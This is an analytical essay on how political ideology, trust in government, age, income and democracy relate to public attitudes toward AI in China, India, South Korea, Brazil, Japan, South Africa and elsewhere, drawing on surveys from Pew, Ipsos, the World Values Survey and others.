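*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) draws on a better set of questions, from a January 2026 Ipsos survey that included 1,000 people in China. The survey measured perceived benefits and risks separately, including the risks of unemployment, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence. In the pooled results from all nine countries surveyed, people who were readier to use military force were also more supportive of military AI. Chinese nationalists might well fit that description, but the result isn't specific to China and doesn't show what nationalists think of AI at home or at work.

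### Trust in the government

Researchers can't test the governing-party hypothesis in the usual way in China, because the same party always governs. Trust in the government is the nearest substitute. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025 about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and its American rival ChatGPT. They distinguished cognitive trust, a belief that the program is competent and reliable, from affective trust, an emotional bond with it.

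DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT in affective trust was larger among people who trusted China's institutions more, and these people also judged DeepSeek's competence more favorably. Political trust may therefore affect beliefs about capability, but in this case it affects which country's AI people believe in, so a person who distrusts the Chinese government and prefers ChatGPT isn't skeptical of AI capability in general.

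The sample limits how far this finding extends. Everyone in it had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI, and reaching ChatGPT from mainland China usually means getting around official restrictions. Most participants were young, and many were students. DeepSeek had also become internationally famous only weeks before the survey began, so national pride could have raised people's opinions of both the chatbot and the country's institutions.

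Trust in government could also affect how risky people think AI is. Some parents told The New York Times (republished in The Star) that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government wouldn't allow harmful ones. These parents may think AI is powerful but see little risk because they expect officials to control it. Trust in government did not predict support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries combined, but it could still do so in China.

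### What people might not tell pollsters

Surveys in China may miss some doubts about AI because promoting AI is government policy. In August 2025 officials published a plan called AI+, which aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Calling a chatbot useless is much less dangerous than criticizing Xi Jinping, the country's leader, but people who doubt the plan may still not want to tell a stranger. They may give the answer that sounds patriotic or stop filling in the questionnaire. Pan and Xu note that controversial questions in China have high rates of noncompletion and that many respondents give socially acceptable answers.

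Self-censorship can reverse an ideological gap in polls if one side hides its views more than the other. Suppose that 30% of liberals and 20% of nationalists privately think AI is overrated. If half of those liberals hide their opinion and all the nationalists answer frankly, a poll will find that 15% of liberals and 20% of nationalists think AI is overrated, turning a real gap of ten points into an apparent gap of five in the other direction.

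Political scientists use *list experiments* to estimate how many people hide an opinion. They give half the respondents a list of, say, three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "AI will do people like me more harm than good". If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 15% agree when asked directly, roughly 15% are hiding their view.

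Those figures are invented, and there seems to be no published list experiment on Chinese attitudes to AI. An estimate of how many people hide their opposition to the Communist Party wouldn't show how many hide their concerns about AI, because admitting that opposition is much riskier than complaining about AI. List experiments are also imprecise. If the number of items people report typically differs from the average by about 0.8, a survey with 500 people in each group has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too large for comparing liberals with nationalists.

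Self-censorship probably doesn't explain all the enthusiasm. Asterisk cites figures showing that 95% are willing to accept AI, but 49% believe it will replace jobs. People who felt obliged to praise AI would presumably avoid saying that it will take jobs. People's behavior also suggests real interest in AI. In 2026, thousands lined up outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw, even though the government had warned about its security risks.

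Zilan Qian, who wrote the Asterisk article, doubts that this behavior is simple enthusiasm. More than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, many of them in the industrial northeast. Qian argues that people learned from the layoffs to treat every new technology as the "last bus", which they must catch or be left behind for good. A person with this attitude could call AI beneficial and still fear it. The argument fits the figures on jobs, but a historical account can't show how many of today's respondents think this way. People who prospered in the 1990s also have good reasons to like new technology.

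Censorship can also change the opinions that people express honestly. Someone who has never seen a critical post about AI may have no doubts to hide, so a list experiment wouldn't find any.

### Officials, scientists and critics

Before generative AI, Chinese leaders mostly thought of AI as specific tools, such as facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Their language has since become more ambitious. The AI+ plan promises "a revolutionary leap in productive ability", though Xi still tells the industry to prioritize practical applications.

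Officials combine this ambition with warnings. In early 2026 Xi told party leaders that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". The government was also preparing a plan for AI's effects on employment. Developers must submit models to regulators before release and label AI-generated content. Some of these controls protect the party from political criticism as well as protecting the public, so strict regulation doesn't necessarily mean officials fear a rogue superintelligence.

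Some leading Chinese scientists do take that danger seriously. Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and his Tsinghua colleagues Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan helped write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in Science that Lundgren and Tallberg cite. The article warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, which implies that Yao and his colleagues don't expect AI to stay weak.

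Nationalist arguments also rest on the assumption that AI is powerful. Chinese schoolchildren learn a saying, inspired by Stalin, that backward countries get beaten. openDemocracy connects it to memories of the Opium Wars, when foreign powers defeated a China that had been slow to industrialize. The Industrial Party, an online community rather than a political party, preaches that industrialization matters most. People who think this way see the danger as China having too little AI.

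Marxism could justify either opposing AI or accepting it. A Marxist might condemn companies that replace workers with machines, but in historical materialism, Marx's theory of history, advances in production also drive society forward. Lyu Xinyu, a prominent scholar of rural and urban inequality, described the collapse of heavy industry in the northeastern city of Shenyang as the result of a historical law that nobody could escape. Someone who sees AI this way may pity the workers who lose their jobs without wanting to stop the technology or doubting that it works.

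Chinese liberals have an obvious reason to worry about the state's use of AI. The elite students' concern about surveillance suggests that such worries exist, though many students who aren't liberals may share them. People who worry about surveillance also tend to assume that it works.

Skepticism about AI's capabilities has no clear link to any political camp in China. Some people hold a milder belief that AI is useful but ordinary. One writer's impression, published in openDemocracy, is that AI feels as normal as a smartphone in China and that most people there don't expect human-level AI soon. This attitude applies to officials and engineers as much as to any ideological camp, and it is very different from the American argument that AI is a con.

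Institutions may explain part of the difference. China doesn't allow independent labor unions, which have been among AI's loudest critics in the West. A writer who called the AI boom a fraud would also be attacking a government program, not just some companies. State media have compared taxi drivers who fear losing work to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century.

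The reaction to self-driving car crashes may be the closest thing to public doubt about what AI can do. According to The Star, such crashes attracted wide attention online before censors removed posts about them. People in any political camp could conclude from the crashes that the cars don't work. Taxi drivers who protested against robotaxis in Wuhan in 2024 complained instead that street-hailed taxis were "on the brink of extinction", which suggests they thought the cars worked well enough to replace them.

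## What does the pattern look like in India and other countries outside the West?

In India, left-wing politicians warn about AI while a right-wing government promotes it. This resembles the American pattern, except that the Indian left mostly assumes AI works well enough to replace people. In South Korea and Brazil, left-of-center presidents have promoted AI. Voters' views are less clear, partly because many people in these countries have heard little about AI.

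### Concern and awareness

In the first half of 2025, Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

| Country | Had heard a lot about AI | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | No answer (calculated) |
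|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| South Africa | 30% | 30% | 42% | 18% | 10% |
| Japan | 53% | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

India's figure is low partly because about a quarter of people gave no answer. Among those who answered, about 26% were mainly concerned, which is close to Japan's level.

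Some of the answers from India may not mean much. Only 46% of Indians had heard even a little about AI, but 74% answered the question about concern, so at least 28% gave an opinion on something they hadn't said they had heard of. They may have been reacting to new technology in general, or trying to be helpful to the interviewer, since Pew surveyed India face to face.

Low awareness doesn't always go with low concern. Almost the same share of Brazilians and South Koreans had heard a lot about AI, yet Brazilians were three times as likely to be mainly concerned.

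Low awareness makes an ideological gap hard to detect. Suppose an Indian survey of 1,000 people includes 140 who have heard a lot about AI, which matches Pew's share. If a third of those 140 are on the left and a third on the right, each group has about 47 people. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is then about 20 percentage points, so even the largest American gaps of 2026 would be barely detectable.

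Counting everyone gives the pollster bigger groups but shrinks the measured gap between left and right. If the two sides differ by 20 points among the well informed and not at all among everyone else, the gap in the whole sample is less than three points. A pollster could easily conclude that ideology doesn't matter, even though it matters a lot among the few people who follow the subject.

Any gap between parties would also be hard to interpret. People who have heard a lot about AI tend to be younger, better educated and online more often. If one party has more of these voters, its supporters may like AI more for reasons unrelated to ideology. Party leaders' opinions about AI should also have little effect on voters who have never heard of it.

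### Different samples, different Indias

Surveys of better-connected Indians find them much more familiar with AI than Pew's national sample. Head Held High's *Insights into Bharats AI Generation* (2026) covers 3,005 people aged 18 to 29 in small towns and semi-rural areas. It found that 91% knew of ChatGPT, 86% had used it and 55% used AI almost daily, but 60% of the respondents were students. In Pew's sample, 19% of Indians under 35 had heard a lot about AI.

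Some surveys differ on whether Indians worry more about AI than people elsewhere. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* describes a survey by the research firm Forrester in which 45% of people in metropolitan India thought AI posed a serious threat to society, compared with 36% of Australians. In Pew's survey, Australians were far more likely than Indians to be mainly concerned (49% against 19%). Forrester's figure leaves out rural India, and the two surveys asked different questions. Someone can think AI is a serious threat and still be more excited than concerned.

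The polling company Ipsos (2026) reports that more than 80% of the Indians surveyed for its AI Monitor said they understood what AI is, and that excitement was stronger than anxiety. Ipsos connects this to the higher social classes, who were already comfortable with digital payments and app-based services. Any comparison of Indian parties would therefore need to account for class.

According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), nervousness about AI rose more sharply in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed, so Pew's figures from early 2025 may already understate Indian concern.

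The broad contrast between countries still held in 2026. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), which draws on a survey of 32 countries, found that Americans were among the most pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and disinformation, and that people in the other English-speaking countries were again relatively nervous. In the survey, 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries. This result does at least concern whether people find that AI works, though saving time is a modest achievement.

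A survey of over 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First also found more optimism in poorer countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

Age and schooling don't fully explain this optimism. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trusted and accepted AI more even after the researchers controlled for both. Survey respondents there may still be unrepresentative in other ways.

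### How Indian parties argue about AI

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which combines Hindu nationalism with support for business, has led India's government since 2014. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the official account, PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Modi told guests that AI would make work "smarter, more efficient and more impactful". He also said it should empower people, particularly in the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

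Modi's optimism differs from that of American accelerationists, and an American progressive could have made most of his points about governing AI. The vision for AI he set out at the summit included national sovereignty and accountable governance. In PMINDIA's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session* (2026), he also called for transparent "glass box" safety rules and said that profit must align with purpose.

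The government is more plainly optimistic about jobs. In a paper from the same month, its press office, PIB, acknowledged that people around the world often see AI as disrupting work, but said AI offered India "a unique opportunity to drive inclusive growth and innovation".

The main opposition party, the center-left Indian National Congress, is much more worried about jobs. ThePrint's *PM Modi pressured to hand over Indian data to foreign power* (2026) quotes its best-known leader, Rahul Gandhi, telling parliament that "lots of our software engineers are going to be replaced by AI". He told the engineers to prepare for a storm, which suggests he does not think AI is mostly hype.

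Gandhi does, however, see benefits for India in AI. He compared it to an engine that runs on data, and argued that India's 1.4 billion people produce a huge supply. He complained that Modi had agreed to a trade deal that would let American companies take this data. Outlook India's *Rahul Gandhi Raises Concerns Over India's Data Sovereignty In US Trade Deal* reports him saying that Indian data could be used to build AI, grow companies and create jobs. The government replied that it had kept its power to regulate data.

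This is partly an ordinary attack by an opposition leader. The Indian National Congress's *Leader of Opposition Shri Rahul Gandhi thrashes govt. over wholesale surrender* (2026) lists the loss of data alongside threats to India's energy supply and farmers. If Congress were in power, it might talk more about AI's opportunities and less about its dangers.

India's communists have argued about whether AI's power is good news. At the end of January 2025, M. V. Govindan, who led the Communist Party of India (Marxist), or CPI(M), in Kerala state, said that AI would lead toward socialism, according to Mathrubhumi's *CPM state secretary MV Govindan interprets social impact of AI*. He reasoned that capitalists would use AI to replace up to 60% of workers, who would then have no money to buy what the capitalists produced, according to The South First's *AI and CPI(M)*. This would bring about the crisis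 of capitalism that Karl Marx had described.

Govindan took it back within days. NewsDrum's *Kerala CPI(M) secretary retracts his stand on Artificial Intelligence* reports that on February 4 he said AI would concentrate wealth and speed up unemployment. The day before, his party had released a draft resolution that stressed the need to regulate AI, according to Raghunath's *Kerala CPI(M) secretary retracts his stand on artificial intelligence*.

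Govindan changed his evaluation of AI but not his belief about what it can do. In both speeches, he expected it to put more than half of workers out of a job. This fits the CPI(M)'s earlier view, in its 2018 political resolution, that AI and robotics could automate work well beyond simple, repetitive tasks.

Other left-wing Indian criticism also treats AI as powerful. The Wire's *Job crisis or sustainable growth* blames AI for layoffs of thousands of Indian technology workers and quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that rich people will use it to replace workers. *India AI Mission* (2026), in Liberation, the magazine of a smaller communist party, CPI(ML) Liberation, describes AI as a strategic technology that shapes military power and economic competition. Its writer, a doctoral student, fears that India will supply the labor, land and electricity for data centers while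 foreign companies keep control.

These examples are similar to the pattern in Norland, the invented country where the left fears AI because it works. But a few speeches and articles can't show how often Indian left-wing writers call AI useless. People who want to talk about layoffs also have a reason to stress AI's power.

### What about Indian voters?

Indian voters may not divide over AI the way their politicians do. Poushter and colleagues compare concern about AI by age, gender, education, internet use and awareness of AI, but not by party or left-right ideology.

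Eighty-nine percent of Indians trust their country to regulate AI effectively, including 71% who have a lot of trust. The BJP won about 37% of the national vote in 2024, so most people who voted for other parties probably share this trust, which suggests that party differences in India have limits. In the United States, by contrast, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trust their country to regulate AI.

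The question was about "their country", however, not Modi. A Congress voter who dislikes the prime minister might still trust Indian courts and officials. Some respondents may also have felt it was unpatriotic to express doubt to an interviewer.

Caste, religion and language affect how Indians vote, as well as left-right ideology, and these identities could also affect their views of particular uses of AI. A Muslim who worries about police harassment has reason to oppose facial recognition, regardless of their economic views. Someone from a caste that suffers a lot of online abuse might welcome software that removes it. A useful Indian poll would ask about these identities as well as party, and about specific uses of AI.

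### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea doesn't fit the American pairing of ideology and attitudes toward AI, at least among politicians. Lee Jae-myung, from the center-left Democratic Party, became president in June 2025 after promising 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) of investment in AI to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. His conservative predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, had set the same goal, so South Koreans would have heard roughly the same enthusiasm for AI from both parties' leaders.

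Pew finished interviewing in South Korea before Lee's election, so his presidency can't explain why so few people there were mainly concerned. South Koreans weren't especially enthusiastic either, as six in ten were equally concerned and excited, the largest share in any of the 25 countries.

Age may matter more than party in South Korea. Poushter and colleagues found that 52% of South Koreans under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Any comparison of parties would need to account for age.

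South Korea could also be a good test of the governing-party hypothesis, that people like AI more when their own side is in power. The presidency moved from right to left in June 2025, and both presidents supported AI. If Democratic Party supporters then became warmer toward AI and conservatives cooler, the change would be hard to attribute to new cues about AI itself. The test would need surveys that asked the same questions before and after the election and reported results by party.

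Brazil's left-wing president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, also treated AI as a way to develop the country. In 2024 his government announced a plan called "AI for the Good of All", which would spend about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) on computing power, AI systems trained in Portuguese, and other projects. It was meant to make Brazil less dependent on foreign companies. Gandhi wants much the same for India, but Lula, as president, could fund his plan.

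President Lula was more enthusiastic about AI than the Brazilian public, as Macron was in France. When Pew surveyed Brazilians in early 2025, nearly half were mainly concerned about AI, almost as many as in the United States, and only 36% trusted their country to regulate it. Lula's supporters could still have been more positive than other Brazilians, but the national figures can't show this.

Brazil looks different again in Public First's 2026 survey, where it was among the countries most positive about AI's effect on society. This may be partly because people can worry about AI in daily life and still expect it to help the country. Age could matter too, since 60% of Brazilians aged 50 and over told Pew they were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35. A survey that reached fewer older people would therefore find more positive views. Opinion may also have improved in the year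 between the surveys.

### Japan and South Africa

Japan is a better place than India to look for an ideological gap because more people there are familiar with AI. Over half had heard a lot about it, the highest share in Pew's survey. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed Japan for most of the period since 1955, passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. This fits the American pattern, in which the right welcomes AI, but it doesn't show that the Japanese left is skeptical of it.

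Japanese attitudes are also hard to sum up as optimistic or pessimistic. In the surveys that Stanford HAI compared, Japanese respondents were consistently among the least likely to agree with statements about AI, whether those statements expressed excitement or nervousness. Some may have weak opinions, while others may avoid agreeing strongly with any survey statement. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), from a commercial polling company, nevertheless calls Japan a case study in fast-rising trust in AI companies. People can trust a company's brand without believing that its technology is powerful, but the trend makes older Japanese polls a poor guide to current opinion.

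In South Africa, the African National Congress, historically a left-wing liberation movement, has governed since 2024 in a coalition that includes the center-right Democratic Alliance. So, as in Germany, sorting people by whether they support the government wouldn't separate left from right.

The South African government has presented AI as a route to development, including through an "AI for Africa" initiative during its 2025 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Among South Africans, 30% were mainly concerned about AI and 18% were mainly excited, while 64% trusted their country to regulate it effectively.

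Separate results for left-wing and right-wing respondents in each country would help most. Lundgren and Tallberg's data on Brazil, India and South Africa could provide these for attitudes to regulation, but not for whether people on the left think AI works.

### What left and right think of American AI rules

Poushter and colleagues compare people on the left and right on one question about AI, whether they trust the United States to regulate it effectively. The answers show how differently the political right can respond outside the West.

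| Country | Left: trusts the US to regulate AI | Right: trusts the US to regulate AI | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 25% | 44% | 19 |
| Japan | 30% | 45% | 15 |
| Argentina | 26% | 40% | 14 |
| Israel | 64% | 77% | 13 |
| Turkey | 30% | 16% | −14 |

Poushter and colleagues did not report a statistically significant gap between left and right in India, South Korea or South Africa. The two sides may have agreed there, or the survey may not have measured the difference well enough.

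In Brazil, 58% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, against 30% of those who were mainly concerned. This doesn't show that the American pairing holds there, with right-wing Brazilians more excited about AI. They may trust American regulators because they like the United States or Donald Trump, who had just returned to office.

In every country surveyed outside the United States, people with a favorable view of the United States were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. The difference was especially large in Turkey, where 57% of those with a favorable view trusted American regulation, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. Turkey's right includes religious and nationalist voters who have long been suspicious of Washington, which may be why the left-right gap is reversed there, with the right less trusting than the left. A right-wing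 Turk and a right-wing Brazilian could therefore hold the same views on AI but differ on whether to trust the United States to regulate it.

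## What predicts attitudes to AI better than left and right?

People who think science and technology make the world better also tend to think AI is good for humanity. This belief about science, called *science optimism*, predicts opinions of AI in more countries than age, religion or views on immigration do. Income, experience with AI and trust in institutions also predict these opinions, though not equally everywhere. Ideology is harder to rank because a study that compared hundreds of predictors gives no results for left-right placement.

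### Predicting who thinks AI is good for humanity

Flanders and Nungsari analyzed the World Values Survey in an October 2026 study. Of the 40,960 people surveyed in 24 countries and territories, 19,389 said AI was good for humanity and 14,414 said it was bad. Flanders and Nungsari trained a program to predict which of these two answers people gave, using 287 other pieces of information about them, such as education, birth year and attitudes toward immigrants. They left out direct clues to where people lived, including language and ethnicity.

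The program builds many small decision trees, each of which sorts people by their answers and corrects some of the errors of earlier trees. Flanders and Nungsari trained it on 64% of the respondents, used another 16% to check it during training, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

They measured the program's accuracy by the *AUC* ("area under the curve"). If you pick at random one person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the AUC is the probability that the program rates the first as more likely to think AI is good. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The program scored 0.769, much better than guessing, but it still ranked nearly one pair in four in the wrong order.

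When Flanders and Nungsari removed the question about whether science and technology make the world better or worse, the AUC fell only slightly, to 0.747, even though that question was the most important predictor. The drop measures what science optimism adds to the other questions, and the program could partly replace the missing question with related ones, such as whether people want experts to make decisions.

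They also trained a separate program for each country, ten times each with different random samples, which provides better evidence. Science optimism was among the ten most useful predictors at least once in every country, and in at least half of the runs in 20 countries. No other predictor made the top ten that often in more than five countries. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) also linked opinions of AI across 20 economies to support for science, as well as to education, religiousness and trust in institutions, though most of these effects were small.

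Explaining attitudes to AI by science optimism may seem circular, since AI is itself a technology. Flanders and Nungsari respond that AI raises questions about surveillance, jobs and machines acting on their own, which a general belief in progress doesn't answer. That is fair, but science optimism still doesn't explain very much, because it doesn't account for why some people believe in progress and others don't.

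The other predictors carry over poorly from one country to another. When Flanders and Nungsari trained a program on 23 countries and tested it on the one they had left out, the average AUC was only 0.654. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was below 0.55, little better than guessing. These results are evidence against the idea that one set of values shapes views of AI everywhere.

The 24 samples also leave out China, India and all of Europe except Andorra, Greece, Slovakia and Sweden. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* reports that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans and Britons, so adding those countries could change the results. More countries may follow, since this wave of the survey runs from 2024 to 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page. Interviewing for these 24 samples began in 2024 or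 2025, before most of the American party gap appeared.

The good-or-bad question measures how people evaluate AI, not how capable they think it is, and it forces a choice that many people don't want to make. When Gallup tested asking whether people were more hopeful or more worried about AI, participants resisted choosing, and one from India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". People with such mixed views may answer a good-or-bad question almost at random, which would make their answers hard to predict from ideology or anything else.

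### Eleven groups with different values

Flanders and Nungsari also asked whether people with similar values share a view of AI. They used software to sort all 40,960 respondents into 11 groups, based on answers about subjects such as religion, family, politics and money. They left out the answers about AI so that the sorting itself wouldn't create differences in views of AI. They then compared what each group thought of it.

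| Main traits of the group | Share of sample | Think AI is good, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|
| Secular, liberal about private life, less trusting of institutions | 9.3% | 62.2% |
| Religious, better off, active in associations | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Religious, well informed, attached to institutions | 12.7% | 60.6% |
| Religious, strict about private life, poorer, in favor of redistribution | 18.4% | 60.3% |
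| Tolerant of rule-breaking but in favor of harsh order | 5.1% | 59.0% |
| Active in civic groups, better off, trusting of institutions | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| Moderately secular and liberal | 8.8% | 55.2% |
| Very secular, liberal and open to outsiders | 9.9% | 54.1% |
| Poorer, politically inactive, somewhat in favor of order | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| Hostile to immigrants and other outsiders | 4.9% | 51.1% |
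| Religious and strict about family life, but not harsh or hostile to outsiders | 8.8% | 49.1% |

Religious people are both near the top and at the bottom of the ranking, and the most secular and liberal group is below the average of 57.4%, so the ranking doesn't run from modern to traditional.

The top and bottom groups differ by 13.1 percentage points, but group membership explains only 0.70% of the variance in individual answers. That percentage is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. For a yes-or-no question, the total variance is the share saying yes multiplied by the share saying no, and the variance between groups is the average squared distance of each group's yes share from the overall yes share.

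Group membership would explain only a small proportion of the variance even if everyone belonged to the top or bottom group. With two equal groups at 62.2% and 49.1%, the overall share is 55.65% and the total variance is 0.5565 × 0.4435, or about 0.247. Each group is 6.55 points from the average, so the variance between groups is 0.0655 squared, or about 0.0043, which is 1.7% of the total. The true figure is lower because most people belong to groups between the two extremes.

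In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious. If we treat the parties as equal in size and ignore independents, the same calculation shows that party explains about 6% of the variation in answers, more than eight times as much as the 11 groups explain. Predicting a person's answer from party alone would give an AUC of about 0.62. Party therefore helps predict an American's fear of AI, but most of the disagreement is within the parties.

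A gap can matter politically even when the percentage is low, because a 24-point difference between two parties' voters can easily decide which bills their leaders support. Values are also still relevant despite the 0.70%, because they separate people within the groups. In the very secular and liberal group, someone whose science optimism was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher was 16.6 points more likely to think AI was good. Among the religious people active in associations, the difference was 4.7 points.

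The groups are less stable than they look in the table. When Flanders and Nungsari changed the software's settings or drew equal numbers from each country, many people ended up in a different group. But even in the versions with equal numbers, the groups explained no more than about 1% of the variation.

### Where left and right come in

Flanders and Nungsari don't mention left-right self-placement in their paper or its appendix. The survey's previous wave included a question about it, and IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists a "left-right political scale" in the 2022 data for Slovakia. If the question was among the 287 pieces of information in the new study, it wasn't prominent enough for them to report. Otherwise, the study can't show whether science optimism is a better predictor than left-right self-placement.

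The nearest substitute is a set of four questions about equality, taxes and subsidies, help for the unemployed and the state's responsibility for people. The answers aren't very consistent with one another, so the measure is rough. In the very secular and liberal group, partly concentrated in Canada and Sweden, people who wanted more redistribution were less likely to think AI was good. This is roughly what American essayists would expect of the left. But the religious, poorer group that most resembles an economic left outside the West was among the most favorable to AI.

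Left-wing views on social questions, unlike those on redistribution, often went with more positive attitudes to AI. Across all 24 samples, people who welcomed immigration or supported universal access to contraception were more likely to think AI was good. A single left-right scale would combine both kinds of view, so their opposite associations with attitudes to AI might cancel out.

Other research doesn't settle how much ideology matters. Biały and colleagues found that researchers had rarely studied political orientation, and that liberals were more positive about AI than conservatives in the existing evidence, as in older American surveys. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) gives ideology a central role and cites evidence that left and right often disagree about AI when regulation or jobs are at stake. The World Values Survey question doesn't cover regulation or jobs, so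 ideology might predict what people want done about AI better than it predicts whether they like it. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right position and support for regulation in their seven countries.

### Age, income and experience with AI

In some countries, age divides people much more than ideology does. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 18% of those aged 18 to 34. The American age gap was much smaller. It may have reversed by June 2026, since Americans under 30 had become slightly more concerned than adults as a whole.

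The table below applies the earlier calculation to several of these gaps. Each row treats the two groups as equal in size and leaves out everyone else, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

| Groups compared | Answer counted | Shares | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeks aged 50 and over / 18–34 | More concerned than excited | 59% / 18% | 18% |
| Democrats / Republicans, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% / 29% | 6% |
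| South Koreans who had heard a lot / a little about AI | More excited than concerned | 39% / 19% | 5% |
| British women / men | More concerned than excited | 47% / 32% | 2% |
| Democrats / Republicans, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% / 50% | 0.01% |

The evidence on gender is mixed. Poushter and colleagues found women more worried about AI than men in some countries, and Biały and colleagues found men more positive about it across many studies. But *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, found no difference between men and women in trust, acceptance or the other main measures.

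Income made a bigger difference in the same survey. People with high incomes were twice as likely as those with lower incomes to trust AI and three times as likely to accept it strongly. Some 70% of them had some training in AI, compared with 18% of people with low incomes, and people with training were almost twice as likely as those without it to trust and accept AI. Training may make people like AI more, or people who already like AI may choose to get training. Income, training, youth and education tend to go together, so adding up their separate effects would count some of the same people's enthusiasm several times.

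Income seems to affect what people hope to gain from AI, while ideology seems to affect how much they worry about who might lose. Ninety percent of people with high incomes expected benefits from AI, compared with 74% of those with low incomes, but concern about harm was similar across income groups. In Britain, the left and right mostly saw similar benefits, but the left was more worried.

### Trust in whom?

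Researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG also estimated what predicts trust in AI. The strongest predictor was confidence that current laws make AI safe and that governments, companies and universities will use it well. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge and training, and −0.08 for concern about risks. These predictors explained 79% of the variation in trust.

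That is far more than any value explains in the World Values Survey, but the comparison is unfair. People who say that the law makes AI safe and that companies will use it well have almost said that they trust it. Flanders and Nungsari predicted opinions of AI from answers about other subjects, which is harder.

In their data, trust in institutions didn't always predict a more favorable view of AI. After the program accounted for other answers, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could even predict an unfavorable one. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that some people may like AI because they trust officials to control it, while others may like it because they distrust officials and think a machine would be fairer, as someone who often has to pay bribes might. The survey can't distinguish these groups because it had no question about whether AI should help officials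 or replace them.

### Democracy and AI in 47 countries

Less democratic countries tend to be more accepting of AI. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) compared each country's average answers in the Melbourne and KPMG survey with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which rates countries from 0 to 10 using 60 indicators of elections, civil liberties and other features of democracy. The index alone explained 48.5% of the variation between countries in average acceptance of AI.

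A country one standard deviation higher on the democracy index was about 0.70 standard deviations lower on acceptance of AI. This gap shrank to 0.24 after Kiss and Rosa-García accounted for national wealth, age, gender, education and knowledge of AI. With the same controls, the link between democracy and trust in AI was no longer statistically significant. The link with acceptance remained when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, so AI's recent effects on politics probably don't explain it.

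One possible reason is that people who live with secretive governments get used to unexplained decisions or learn to defer to authority. Differences in democracy may also partly explain why people in emerging economies accept AI more than people in richer countries, since controlling for democracy cut the gap by about a third.

The result could still come from the survey company's use of online panels, which in poorer countries tend to reach richer and better-educated people, who like AI more. If those countries are also less democratic, their averages would look too favorable. Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for education, but they had only 47 countries and 11 predictors in their fullest analysis, which makes it easy to mistake chance patterns for real ones. They warn about both problems. Self-censorship, which may affect surveys in China, could also raise the averages in other authoritarian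 countries.

### Why country averages mislead

The democracy index explains 48.5% of the variation between country averages, which can't be compared directly with the 0.70% of variation between individuals that Flanders and Nungsari's 11 groups explain. Averaging removes the disagreements between people in the same country, which account for most of the variation. If 60% of people worldwide like AI and countries typically differ from that figure by ten points, the total variance is 0.24 and the variance between countries is 0.01, or about 4% of the total. A trait that explains half of the differences between countries would then explain only about 2% of the differences between people.

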